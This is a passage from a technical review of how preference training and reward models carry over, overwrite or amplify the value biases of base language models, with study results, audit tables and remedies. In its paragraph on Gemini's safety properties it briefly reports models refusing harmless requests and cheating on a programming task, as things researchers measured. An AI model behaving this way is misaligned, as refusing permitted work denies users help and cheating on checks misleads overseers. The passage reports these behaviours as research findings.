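A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains seven copies of A and one of B. If B leads by 0.85, B's advantage is 2.47 and each A's is −0.35. The advantages are the same if B leads by only 0.02, because the lead cancels out of the fraction, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows for any such group. In both cases the policy learns as though B were ahead by about 2.8 points, so a lead that should have reduced A's share from 90% to 88% could eliminate A.

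Only an exact tie in reward is safe, and reward models rarely produce one. Small random differences partly cancel across prompts, but differences that come from a bias inherited from the base model favour the same kind of answer each time, so their effects add up. A bias that looks negligible in the raw scores may therefore have a large effect under GRPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation addresses the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe because it restores the size of the updates, but it also enlarges the noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that for a given amount of noise in the rewards, the minimum error of the update doubles each time the reward variance halves. One alternative is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. If a group's scores have a fiftieth of the batch's standard deviation, its advantages are then a fiftieth of the size they would be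 if divided by the group's own standard deviation. Some developers leave out the division, but *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that many implementations still include it by default, so it is worth checking the code.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped the division from their method for this reason. They also trained Llama models with ordinary GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real users, using scores from a public reward model. On a benchmark that counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same question, the count fell from 5.28 to 2.08 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 2.95 to 2.31 for the 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged that the quality of both models' answers had improved a great deal. The loss of variety could come from magnified near-ties or from a reward model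 that prefers typical answers, and the experiment does not separate the two.

### What the policy learns from other prompts

The odds formula treats each prompt separately, as if the policy had different parameters for each one. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on well-covered prompts also changes its answers to the others. The general form of the theorem on reward variance allows for this by using the average variance across all training prompts. Flat scores on one topic have little effect on that average if scores on the other topics differ clearly between answers.

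In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine test rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to try something else when the usual tool fails. In nearly all their runs, the policy learned to switch either on most or all of the rules or on none, so it needed to succeed often enough at the general skill rather than at each separate action.

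Behaviour learned on some prompts can carry over to others and fill a gap in the preference data, much as reward models trained on English comparisons sometimes work in other languages. It can also spread a preference to people who do not share it. If American annotators prefer frank advice about work, the policy may become franker with a user in Kuala Lumpur, even though the reward model scores frank and indirect advice equally for that user's prompt. The KL penalty would limit this change only if similar prompts were in the reinforcement learning set. For prompts missing from the set, neither the score nor the penalty applies directly, so the policy's behaviour depends entirely on what carries over from other prompts.

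### When the policy and the reward model start from different models

A mismatch between the two starting models has a measurable cost. Malik and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, always starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2. Its average on nine standard tests was 54.1. They set β to 0.05 and used prompts from Tülu's own preference data. The reward models differed in their starting model and in the comparisons they had learned from:

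| Reward model's starting model | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Picking the best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct, first model | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct, second model | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tülu SFT | Tülu only | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu only | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
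| Tülu SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The Llama-based reward models were better at ranking answers, both on the benchmark and when choosing the best of 16 answers that Tülu had already written. But policies trained on their scores improved by at most 2.3 points, while policies trained with Tülu-based reward models improved by more than 5, even though both kinds of reward model learned from the same comparisons. The gap remained when the researchers lowered β to 0.0325. Training the reward model and the policy on different prompts also reduced the gain, but by less.

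Among reward models that matched the policy in both respects, benchmark accuracy mattered only up to a point. Three were deliberately trained on flipped preferences and scored between 6.1 and 42.0 on RewardBench 2, and their policies reached only 38.0 to 56.4. The other nine scored between 49.8 and 68.7, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

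The experiment does not establish the cause. Low reward variance is one possibility, because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, but the researchers did not report the variance for these runs. The experiment also does not test the effect of different pretraining, because Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model and differ only in their later training. The researchers left out reward models from other families, such as Gemma or Qwen, because they divide text into tokens differently, which makes them harder to combine with the policy.

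The nine tests measured skills such as mathematics and following instructions, not values. Training with a matching reward model clearly improved those skills more than training with a mismatched one. But on a question the preference data don't cover, the same match could turn odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, and the nine tests would not detect the change.

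## Measuring whether training changed the model's values

To find out whether training changed a model's values, a developer can save a copy of the model at each stage, ask every copy the same questions, and compare the positions in the answers. This shows whether a bias existed before preference training, and whether that training kept it, strengthened it, or replaced it with the annotators' views.

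### Asking the same questions at every stage

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used this method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They had GPT-4o rewrite prompts from PRISM as questions, grouped the questions by meaning, and chose 11 topics on which people's values differ, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. After removing factual questions, they sampled 50 per topic, or 550 in total. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

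For each saved copy of a model, the measurement has four steps:

1. Sample five answers to every question.
2. Have GPT-4o judge whether each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral, and record the probability it gives to each stance.
3. Average these probabilities over the five answers and then over the topic's 50 questions.
4. Subtract the averages at the start of a training stage from those at the end. Bhatia's team calls the difference the drift.

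Suppose the averages for immigration are 30% support, 60% neutral and 10% oppose before a stage, and 45%, 45% and 10% after it. The drift is then +0.15 for support, −0.15 for neutral and 0 for oppose. The three drifts always add up to zero, apart from rounding.

GPT-4o seems to be a reliable enough judge for this purpose. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with it on 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases. The small number of questions is a bigger limitation. With 50 questions, the margin of error on a topic's average can be as large as 0.14, although asking every copy the same questions cancels part of this error when measuring drift.

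The wording of a topic can also mislead the judge. One topic is simply "racism". When the researchers later trained a model to prefer answers that oppose racism, its measured support for racism rose by 0.18. GPT-4o may have counted support for fighting racism as support for the topic. An auditor should phrase each topic as a claim that a person could clearly be for or against.

### The stances that supervised fine-tuning sets

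Bhatia's team fine-tuned four pretrained models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca left the probability of a neutral answer almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

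These changes matched the data, in which GPT-4o classed 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive. However, 62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples were refusals. A model that has learned to avoid a subject can therefore look as if it has learned moderate views on it.

WildChat's answers also came from a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. When another developer fine-tunes on them, the new model may pick up the preferences of OpenAI's annotators before its own preference training begins. A stance that the model learned during supervised fine-tuning may therefore still have come from annotators.

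It is hard to say what stances a model had before supervised fine-tuning, because a pretrained model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the request. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, with 100 different lead-ins. They tested Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two model families that Ai2 has published at each stage of training. A pretrained model might strongly favour 7 after one lead-in and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, it gave almost the same mix of answers whatever the lead-in, and this mix closely matched one the pretrained model had already given.

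If stances behave like digits, part of the drift that Bhatia and colleagues measured may be a model settling on one of several stances it could already express. They prompted the pretrained models by adding only "Response:" after each question, and another wording might have given a different starting point. An auditor should ask a pretrained model each question in many wordings and report the spread of its answers.

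### Preference data with a small value gap

For preference training, Bhatia's team used two common datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and tries to make the preferred answer beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. The table gives the drift on three topics after training on UltraFeedback, in the order support, neutral, oppose:

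| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for only some of them. SimPO raised the share of answers supporting climate action by 27 percentage points. That is more than the 15 points by which Alpaca had raised support for immigration, a change the researchers present as evidence that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values. Although all three algorithms learned from the same pairs, they also moved the model in different directions. PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers on climate and immigration into support, while DPO turned them mostly into opposition.

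GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so these figures show the effect of an AI's preferences. The helpful-harmless data comes from people, and training on it left the stances on abortion about as stable.

Bhatia and colleagues explain the stability by the value gap, which is the difference in stance between the preferred and the rejected answer. They measured it as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities:

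gap = √[(difference in support)² + (difference in neutral)² + (difference in oppose)²]

If the preferred answer scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rejected one scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gap is √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14. If the preferred answer scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and the rejected one scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the gap is 1.13. The largest possible gap is about 1.41. In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap and differed mainly in length, tone or style. We would expect this if candidate answers rarely contrast in values, as Zhang and colleagues found when they sampled answers from ordinary models.

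A wide gap alone does not predict a shift, because it does not show which answer annotators preferred. If they chose the supportive answer in half of the wide-gap pairs and the opposing answer in the other half, the average gap would be large, but the pairs would not push the model toward either side overall. An auditor should therefore also calculate the average of the preferred answer's support minus the rejected answer's support.

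### What a wide value gap does

To test this explanation, Bhatia's team built pairs with a wide gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics from the two datasets and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one answer that supported the value in question and one that opposed it. In one version of the data, the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version they reversed the labels. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama, starting from the copy fine-tuned on WildChat:

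| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference training can overwrite a model's stance. On abortion, DPO turned a mostly neutral model into one that nearly always took whichever side the labels favoured. The researchers write that DPO only partly shifts a model towards a stance it seldom took before. That may hold for immigration, but it does not fit the rise of 0.90 on abortion.

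They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the earlier stance because of its KL penalty, and that SimPO's effects are modest because of its fixed margin. These explanations are plausible, and weakening the penalty did let PPO move the model further. But DPO ran with a learning rate 20 times higher than the other two, so part of its larger effect may come from this setting instead of the method.

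The results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca also contradict the general claim about PPO. When the labels favoured opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.42 on climate action and 0.54 on economic and social policy, while DPO raised it by only 0.11 and 0.31. However, the paper prints identical drifts for the Alpaca-tuned Llama and Qwen models, probably because of a copying error, so these figures may be wrong for one of the two models.

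If the figures are right for either model, a likely explanation is that PPO can only reward answers the policy writes, while DPO trains on both answers in every pair. The Alpaca-tuned model must have opposed abortion at least 17% of the time, since DPO later lowered its opposition by that much, so PPO had some opposing answers to reinforce. The WildChat-tuned model mostly stayed neutral and may have produced very few.

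In these experiments, ordinary preference training preserves the stance the model had after fine-tuning. That stance may differ from the pretrained model's, since fine-tuning on WildChat and Alpaca pushed it in different directions. Finding that preference training changed little is therefore weak evidence that a bias comes from pretraining.

### Tracing a bias to the pretrained model

A bias that first appears during fine-tuning can also be caused by pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. For most biases, they compared a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a prompt that might bias it. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much to allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%.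 Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

On one test of whether believable conclusions distort logical reasoning, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and Google's pretrained T5 scored −0.03. After instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Comparing copies of each model saved before and after tuning would link both changes to fine-tuning, but it wouldn't show why the scores moved in opposite directions. The models were tuned on different instruction data, so either the data or the pretrained models could explain the difference.

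To separate the two, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion) on both their own and each other's instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. Most of the OLMo-based models still scored below zero on this test, and most of the T5-based models above zero.

Across all 32 biases, two models that shared a pretrained model were on average 11% closer to each other than two that did not. Two that shared instruction data were only 4% closer. The researchers also calculated a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Pretraining mattered more than instruction data, but the groups overlapped heavily in every case.

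The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned on shared datasets. The swap is still limited evidence about preference training, because none of the researchers' own runs included it. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which may have preserved some of the differences between the models. Cognitive biases may also behave differently from opinions about immigration.

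Murthy and colleagues did follow models through preference training. They used a task that psychologists had designed to study politeness. In one scenario, someone who knows about baking tastes a friend's cake and privately gives it between one and five stars. The model then chooses what this person would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". A formula turns the choices into weights:

P(phrase) ∝ exp(α · [w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · impression])

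Information is how well the phrase conveys the true rating, and kindness is how good it makes the cake seem. Impression is how clearly the phrase shows the balance between honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. A larger α means the speaker more reliably picks the phrase with the highest total. The researchers looked for the weights that best explained each saved copy's choices.

The team trained Qwen and Llama models on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's data, using DPO or PPO, which gave eight combinations. The models' value weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama, whichever dataset and method the team used. Both models ended up with more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback and more weight on kindness after training on Anthropic's data.

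The one exception was a separate number for the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to project, where 1 means pure information. PPO brought all four of its combinations to about 0.7, while DPO brought Qwen almost to 1 and left Llama lower. So the training method can determine whether a difference between base models persists.

All eight combinations started from instruction-tuned models, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. The team first fine-tuned every model on the preferred answers, which may have reduced the differences between Qwen and Llama. The reward model for PPO was trained on parts of both datasets, so the PPO runs are a poor test of how much the choice of dataset matters.

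### Evidence that feedback moves opinions

Older studies found larger changes. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They measured how closely each model's answer probabilities matched those of 60 groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares OpenAI's pretrained davinci with text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback:

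| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The closest groups shifted from moderates and people on low incomes to liberals and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues note that the new groups resemble the annotators described in the InstructGPT paper, though they cannot tell who labelled the data for OpenAI's commercial models. AI21's feedback-tuned model shifted in the same direction by roughly half as much, with liberals going from 0.019 behind the very conservative group to 0.010 ahead of it, although Santurkar and colleagues describe this model as similar to the untuned ones.

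But text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than davinci did, including liberals, mainly because it usually gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer. If 60% of a group chooses the first of two answers and 40% the second, a model that splits evenly between them scores 0.9 on this measure, while one that always gives the majority's answer scores only 0.6. When the researchers compared the models with each group's most common opinion instead, text-davinci-003 came close to liberals and moderates. Its training had apparently changed whose opinions it gave and removed most of the variety. The study had no saved copies of the model from the stages in between, so it cannot show how much of this came from supervised fine-tuning.

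In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared training stages for most of their nine Llama 2 and Mistral models. On 245 questions from international surveys, training increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The pretrained Llama 2's answers matched Nigerian opinion 2.5 points more than American opinion, while those of Meta's chat version matched American opinion 3.5 points more. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans. Training also helped speakers of American English more than speakers of Indian or Nigerian English, mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

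Ryan and colleagues also found a case where a reward model's bias did not reach the policy. They had the reward model for Starling, a chatbot based on Mistral, score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. For the countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017, the reward model's ranking correlated at 0.93 with American opinion. But the policy trained on its scores ranked countries much like other Mistral models did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's.

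They conclude that the reward had little influence because the reinforcement learning prompts did not include such questions. This is plausible, but they ranked countries for the policies by how predictable each answer was as text. A country name that appears often in the pretraining data is easier to predict, whatever the model's opinion of the country. The similarity among Mistral models may therefore partly reflect how often they had seen each name.

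### What newer models show

Studies since 2025 have found that training changes a model's values in some cases and not in others, and the preference data appears to explain some of the difference. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models through each training stage. In the chat model, a preference for harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply at DPO. The reasoning model also went through DPO, but its preference stayed near the pretrained level throughout. The chat model's preference pairs compared ways of responding to users, while the reasoning model's compared strong with weak reasoning. The two models probably differed in their fine-tuning data too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value gap, but the timing in the chat model is evidence against a general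 rule that preference training leaves values unchanged.

Political opinions in OLMo 3 appear to change less. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that the pretrained model already leaned in the same direction on policy issues as the later versions. The correlation between the stances in the training data and those in the model's answers was 0.91 after pretraining and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. However, a correlation stays the same if the model's positions on every issue shift by the same amount, such as ten points to the left.

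*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that stereotyping also changed little in a small OLMo 2 model. The test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one about another group, and 50% means no overall preference. The model scored 59.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after DPO and about 59.4% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That last stage rewarded correct answers, so it put little pressure on the model's stereotypes.

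The strongest recent support for *Value Drifts* comes from a commercial system. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update from 2026, compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two kinds of model were very similar in how often they gave unsafe answers, refused harmless requests or cheated on a programming task. The researchers did not expect this result and do not extend it to other model families. Their follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, so knowing the stage at which a trait appears is evidently not enough to identify the examples that cause it.

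Some findings look more like amplification of existing tendencies. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and did so more strongly after instruction tuning and RLHF. In the experiment with random digits, preference training and reinforcement learning mostly made answers that were already common after supervised fine-tuning even more common. Samanta and colleagues found this pattern in most of their 15 tasks, but choosing a random digit doesn't express a value, and annotators' opinions may do more to counteract a model's existing tendencies.

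Many newer surveys test only finished models, so they cannot show whether training changed a model's values. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) finds that GPT-5 matches international survey answers better than older models do, with large differences between countries. People outside OpenAI don't have saved copies of the model from each stage of training, so they cannot tell which stage produced those differences.

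### Telling the three outcomes apart

Suppose that, when asked the earlier question about a difficult manager, a fine-tuned model advises frankness in 80% of its replies, while annotators who see both kinds of advice choose frankness 30% of the time. If the policy still advises frankness about 80% of the time after preference training, the bias has persisted. If the share falls to 35%, the annotators' views have largely replaced it. If the share rises to 95%, training has amplified it.

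Reporting odds as well as percentages helps because a strong amplification can look like a small change in probability near the top of the scale. A 15-point rise from 80% to 95% increases the odds nearly fivefold, from 4:1 to 19:1, while a 15-point fall from 80% to 65% only roughly halves them.

The policy's answers are not enough for a diagnosis when annotators share its leaning. If they had chosen frankness 95% of the time, a rise to 95% could mean that the policy had learned their preference or that training had strengthened its old habit. The auditor then needs evidence from the preference data, the reward model and, where the budget allows, extra training runs:

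| What to check | Left in place | Overwritten by annotators' views | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance before and after preference training | Changes by no more than the margin of error | Moves towards the annotators' choices, even against the earlier leaning | Moves further in the earlier direction than the annotators' choices would explain |
| Value gap in the preference pairs | Small, or equally often in each direction | Wide, and mostly in one direction | Often small, or in favour of the earlier leaning |
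| Reward scores for the policy's own answers | Almost equal for different stances | Higher for the annotators' stance | Higher for the stance the policy already favours, even when the answers are equally good |
| Variety of stances when the policy answers repeatedly | About the same | Can rise or fall | Falls |
| Same preference data, another base model | The two policies stay as different as before | The two policies become more alike | Policies with opposite leanings move further apart |
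| Same pairs, labels reversed | Little change either way | The stance moves the other way | The earlier leaning still grows, if it comes from the reward model's base model |

Reversing the labels is the most informative of these checks because it changes only what the data rewards. DPO passed this test for overwriting the WildChat-tuned Llama's stance on abortion, which followed the labels in both directions. SimPO moved the same model's stance by 0.43 when the labels favoured support, but not at all when they favoured opposition. An auditor who tested only the labels favouring support would have wrongly concluded that SimPO could teach the model either view.

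A model can show more than one outcome. text-davinci-003's answers moved towards a different set of people and also lost most of their variety, so a single label would describe only part of the change. The outcome can also differ between topics, and drifts in opposite directions cancel out in an overall average. An auditor should therefore fill in the table separately for each topic and group of users.

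## Correcting the gaps

The right remedy depends on what caused the fault. More comparisons will not remove a bias that comes from the KL penalty, and if annotators never saw certain answers, the data will still lack them after the penalty is improved. The table pairs common audit results with the remedy to try first.

| Audit result | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The data lack a group of people, a topic or a kind of answer | Collect those comparisons |
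| The group is in the data, but the majority outvotes it | Give its comparisons their own weights or their own reward model |
| Scores follow surface features, such as a country's name | Use a judge that writes down cultural criteria first |
| The policy overlooks customs that the user doesn't mention | Train a reward model on everyday situations |
| A finished reward model has a simple bias, such as one about length | Remove that feature from its representations |
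| The reward model matches people's choices but the policy doesn't | Change the penalty |
| Nothing gives a trustworthy score | Use uncertainty estimates, written criteria or new fine-tuning data |

### Collecting the missing comparisons

*CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) collected preferences about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Existing datasets had few questions on social norms and everyday common sense, so the researchers asked native speakers studying abroad to write some. The students looked for ideas in social media posts about culture shock, where people describe customs they had taken for granted at home. The full set has 3,490 questions. Nine native speakers rated answers from nine language models for cultural fit on a scale of 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question became a preference pair.

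The researchers then trained four models with DPO. On Chinese questions, Gemma's average score rose from 6.49 to 6.89, Qwen's from 7.28 to 7.61, Llama's from 3.78 to 4.88 and Mistral's from 3.53 to 3.61. CARE also worked better than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times its size. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with little cultural knowledge hardly improve. Mistral fits this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low and gained the most, so a developer should try training on a small batch before ruling a model out.

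Collecting data on this scale is cheap, but only two annotators supplied the main Arabic ratings, and they cannot represent the whole Arab world. The candidate answers also came from ordinary language models, so any value absent from those answers would still be missing from the data unless the developer deliberately generated more varied ones. The experiments trained policies directly, so it is unclear how much the same data would improve a reward model.

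### Choosing which comparisons to pay for

Active learning is meant to save money by selecting the comparisons that would teach the model most. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt. A small ensemble predicted a score and an uncertainty for every answer, and a selection rule picked two answers for a judge to compare. The researchers retrained the ensemble on each batch of comparisons and repeated the process.

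The best selection rules tested picked pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. Reward models gained less from selection and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match a model trained on a full dataset without active selection. Random selection also worked well for reward models, perhaps because it kept the data varied.

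*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, comparing answers whose predicted scores are nearly tied. The Bradley-Terry model offers a way to reconcile the two. For a single feature, the information that one comparison gives about the feature's weight is

p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. The first factor is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when p is 90%, so a tie is almost three times as informative if the feature differs equally in both pairs. But two answers that are tied because they are nearly identical give almost no information. To fill a known gap, a developer should look for pairs with similar scores that differ clearly on the missing value, such as an equally clear local and American answer.

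*ActiveUltraFeedback* used a language model as the judge, and generating 30 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute. It selects answers but not prompts or annotators, so it cannot detect missing topics or communities. The members of its ensemble also share one frozen base model, so they may all give the same wrong score.

### Preferences that the majority outvotes

When a group's comparisons are in the data but too few to affect the score, a developer can train a separate version of the reward model for that group. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) propose a method, SCPO, that uses an existing "global" reward model to decide which of a country's comparisons matter most. It has two steps:

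1. Keep a pair only if the global model gives the locally preferred answer less than a set chance of winning, such as 50%. This removes preferences that the global model already predicts.
2. Train on the remaining pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, multiplying each pair's loss by

weight = min(1, exp((r_global(preferred) − r_global(rejected)) / t))

When t is 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.61 if the global model scores the locally preferred answer 0.5 points too low, and 0.05 if the score is 3 points too low. Oh's team reasons that mild disagreements reflect subtle cultural differences, while strong ones are more likely to reflect errors or extreme views.

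They trained reward models for seven countries on PRISM data. The table shows how often a small OpenAssistant reward model predicted the choices of held-out participants:

| Country | Global model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SCPO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
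| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

With the larger Tülu 3 reward model, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 62.9% accuracy and the weighting alone averaged 63.0%, while adding the filter lowered accuracy to 61.4%. The results for single countries are also uncertain, because the study included countries with just over 20 participants and held out 15% of participants for testing. A country with 30 participants would have only four or five people in its test set.

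It is also unclear how much of the minority's view SCPO preserves. When a country's participants disagreed with the global model on a pair, the tuned version matched the participants' choice 28.7% of the time, barely more than ordinary fine-tuning (27.4%). An untuned version matched it 40.6% of the time and lost only 0.7 points of overall accuracy, so a developer who cares about distinctive preferences might choose that one. Filtering without weighting matched the participants on 63.0% of these pairs, but overall accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing, because the model had learned to make the opposite choice from the global model.

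If the global model has a strong inherited bias against local phrasing, SCPO gives the lowest weights to the pairs that would correct that bias. SCPO also treats each country as one culture and uses only English conversations, even for Mexico, Chile and Israel.

### A judge that writes its criteria first

Most of the reward models tested on the cultural benchmark CARB reacted more to surface features than to cultural facts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues responded with Think-as-Locals, which trains a language model to write cultural criteria for a question before it chooses between two answers. During reinforcement learning, the model receives +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. A second reward measures how much the written criteria raise the probability of the correct choice, compared with choosing without them.

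The researchers tested the judges in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Training raised CARB scores from 62.6% to 78.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 71.4% to 84.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. After training, changes to a cultural fact affected the smaller judge's verdicts more than changes to wording or language did.

Much of the gain probably comes from the training data. RM-R1, another judge that reasons before choosing, reached 75.5% when the team retrained it on the same data using a Qwen model of the same size, about 3 points below the new method. This kind of judge is also slower than a conventional reward model because it writes out its reasoning for every pair. Its criteria may sound well informed and still be wrong, so people from the culture should read a sample of them.

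### Customs that nobody mentions

A user who asks how to behave at a farewell party rarely states the local custom about presents. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for such cases. They collected about 1,600 cultural norms from existing datasets and had language models turn each into everyday situations that depend on the norm without stating it. One model tried to answer without seeing the norm, and another checked whether the situation gave enough clues and whether it revealed the norm. This produced 4,192 questions about 19 cultures.

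In one test case, a colleague in Germany receives a leaving present, and the norm is to open it straight away. General reward models gave the higher score to a warm reply that suggested opening it later in private, while CRISP's reward model gave it to the reply that followed the norm.

The team then used the 4-billion-parameter reward model to train three policies with GRPO. All three improved on the team's own test, NormCompass, by 0.24 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. That result is partly circular, because GPT-based scoring both labelled the reward model's training data and marked the test. CultureForest, a benchmark with its own marking scheme, is a better check:

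| Policy | Before training | General Skywork reward model | CRISP | CRISP with norm check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 56.2 | 24.0 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 60.1 | 29.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 39.9 | 31.9 | 51.8 | 53.7 |

The policies therefore improved, but on CultureForest only the weakest one gained much. The norm check in the last column is an extra reward from a model that reads the written norm and judges whether the policy relied on it. Yuan's team blames the fall to 58.8 mainly on badly formatted answers. Formatting might also explain part of the collapse under the Skywork reward model.

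Training with CRISP made answers worse when the original policy had already identified the norm clearly, though the norm check reduced this damage. A language model produced the labels from one-sentence norms, so the reward model may apply "Germans open presents at once" even to Germans who prefer to wait.

### Removing a simple bias from a finished reward model

Developers who cannot retrain a reward model can sometimes edit it. The method that Fein and colleagues propose starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as a short and a long version of the same correct answer. The developer averages the model's internal representations of each kind and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that stands for the feature. If the last layer calculates the score from the representation h with weights w, removing the direction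 gives

new score = old score − α · (w · p) · (p · h)

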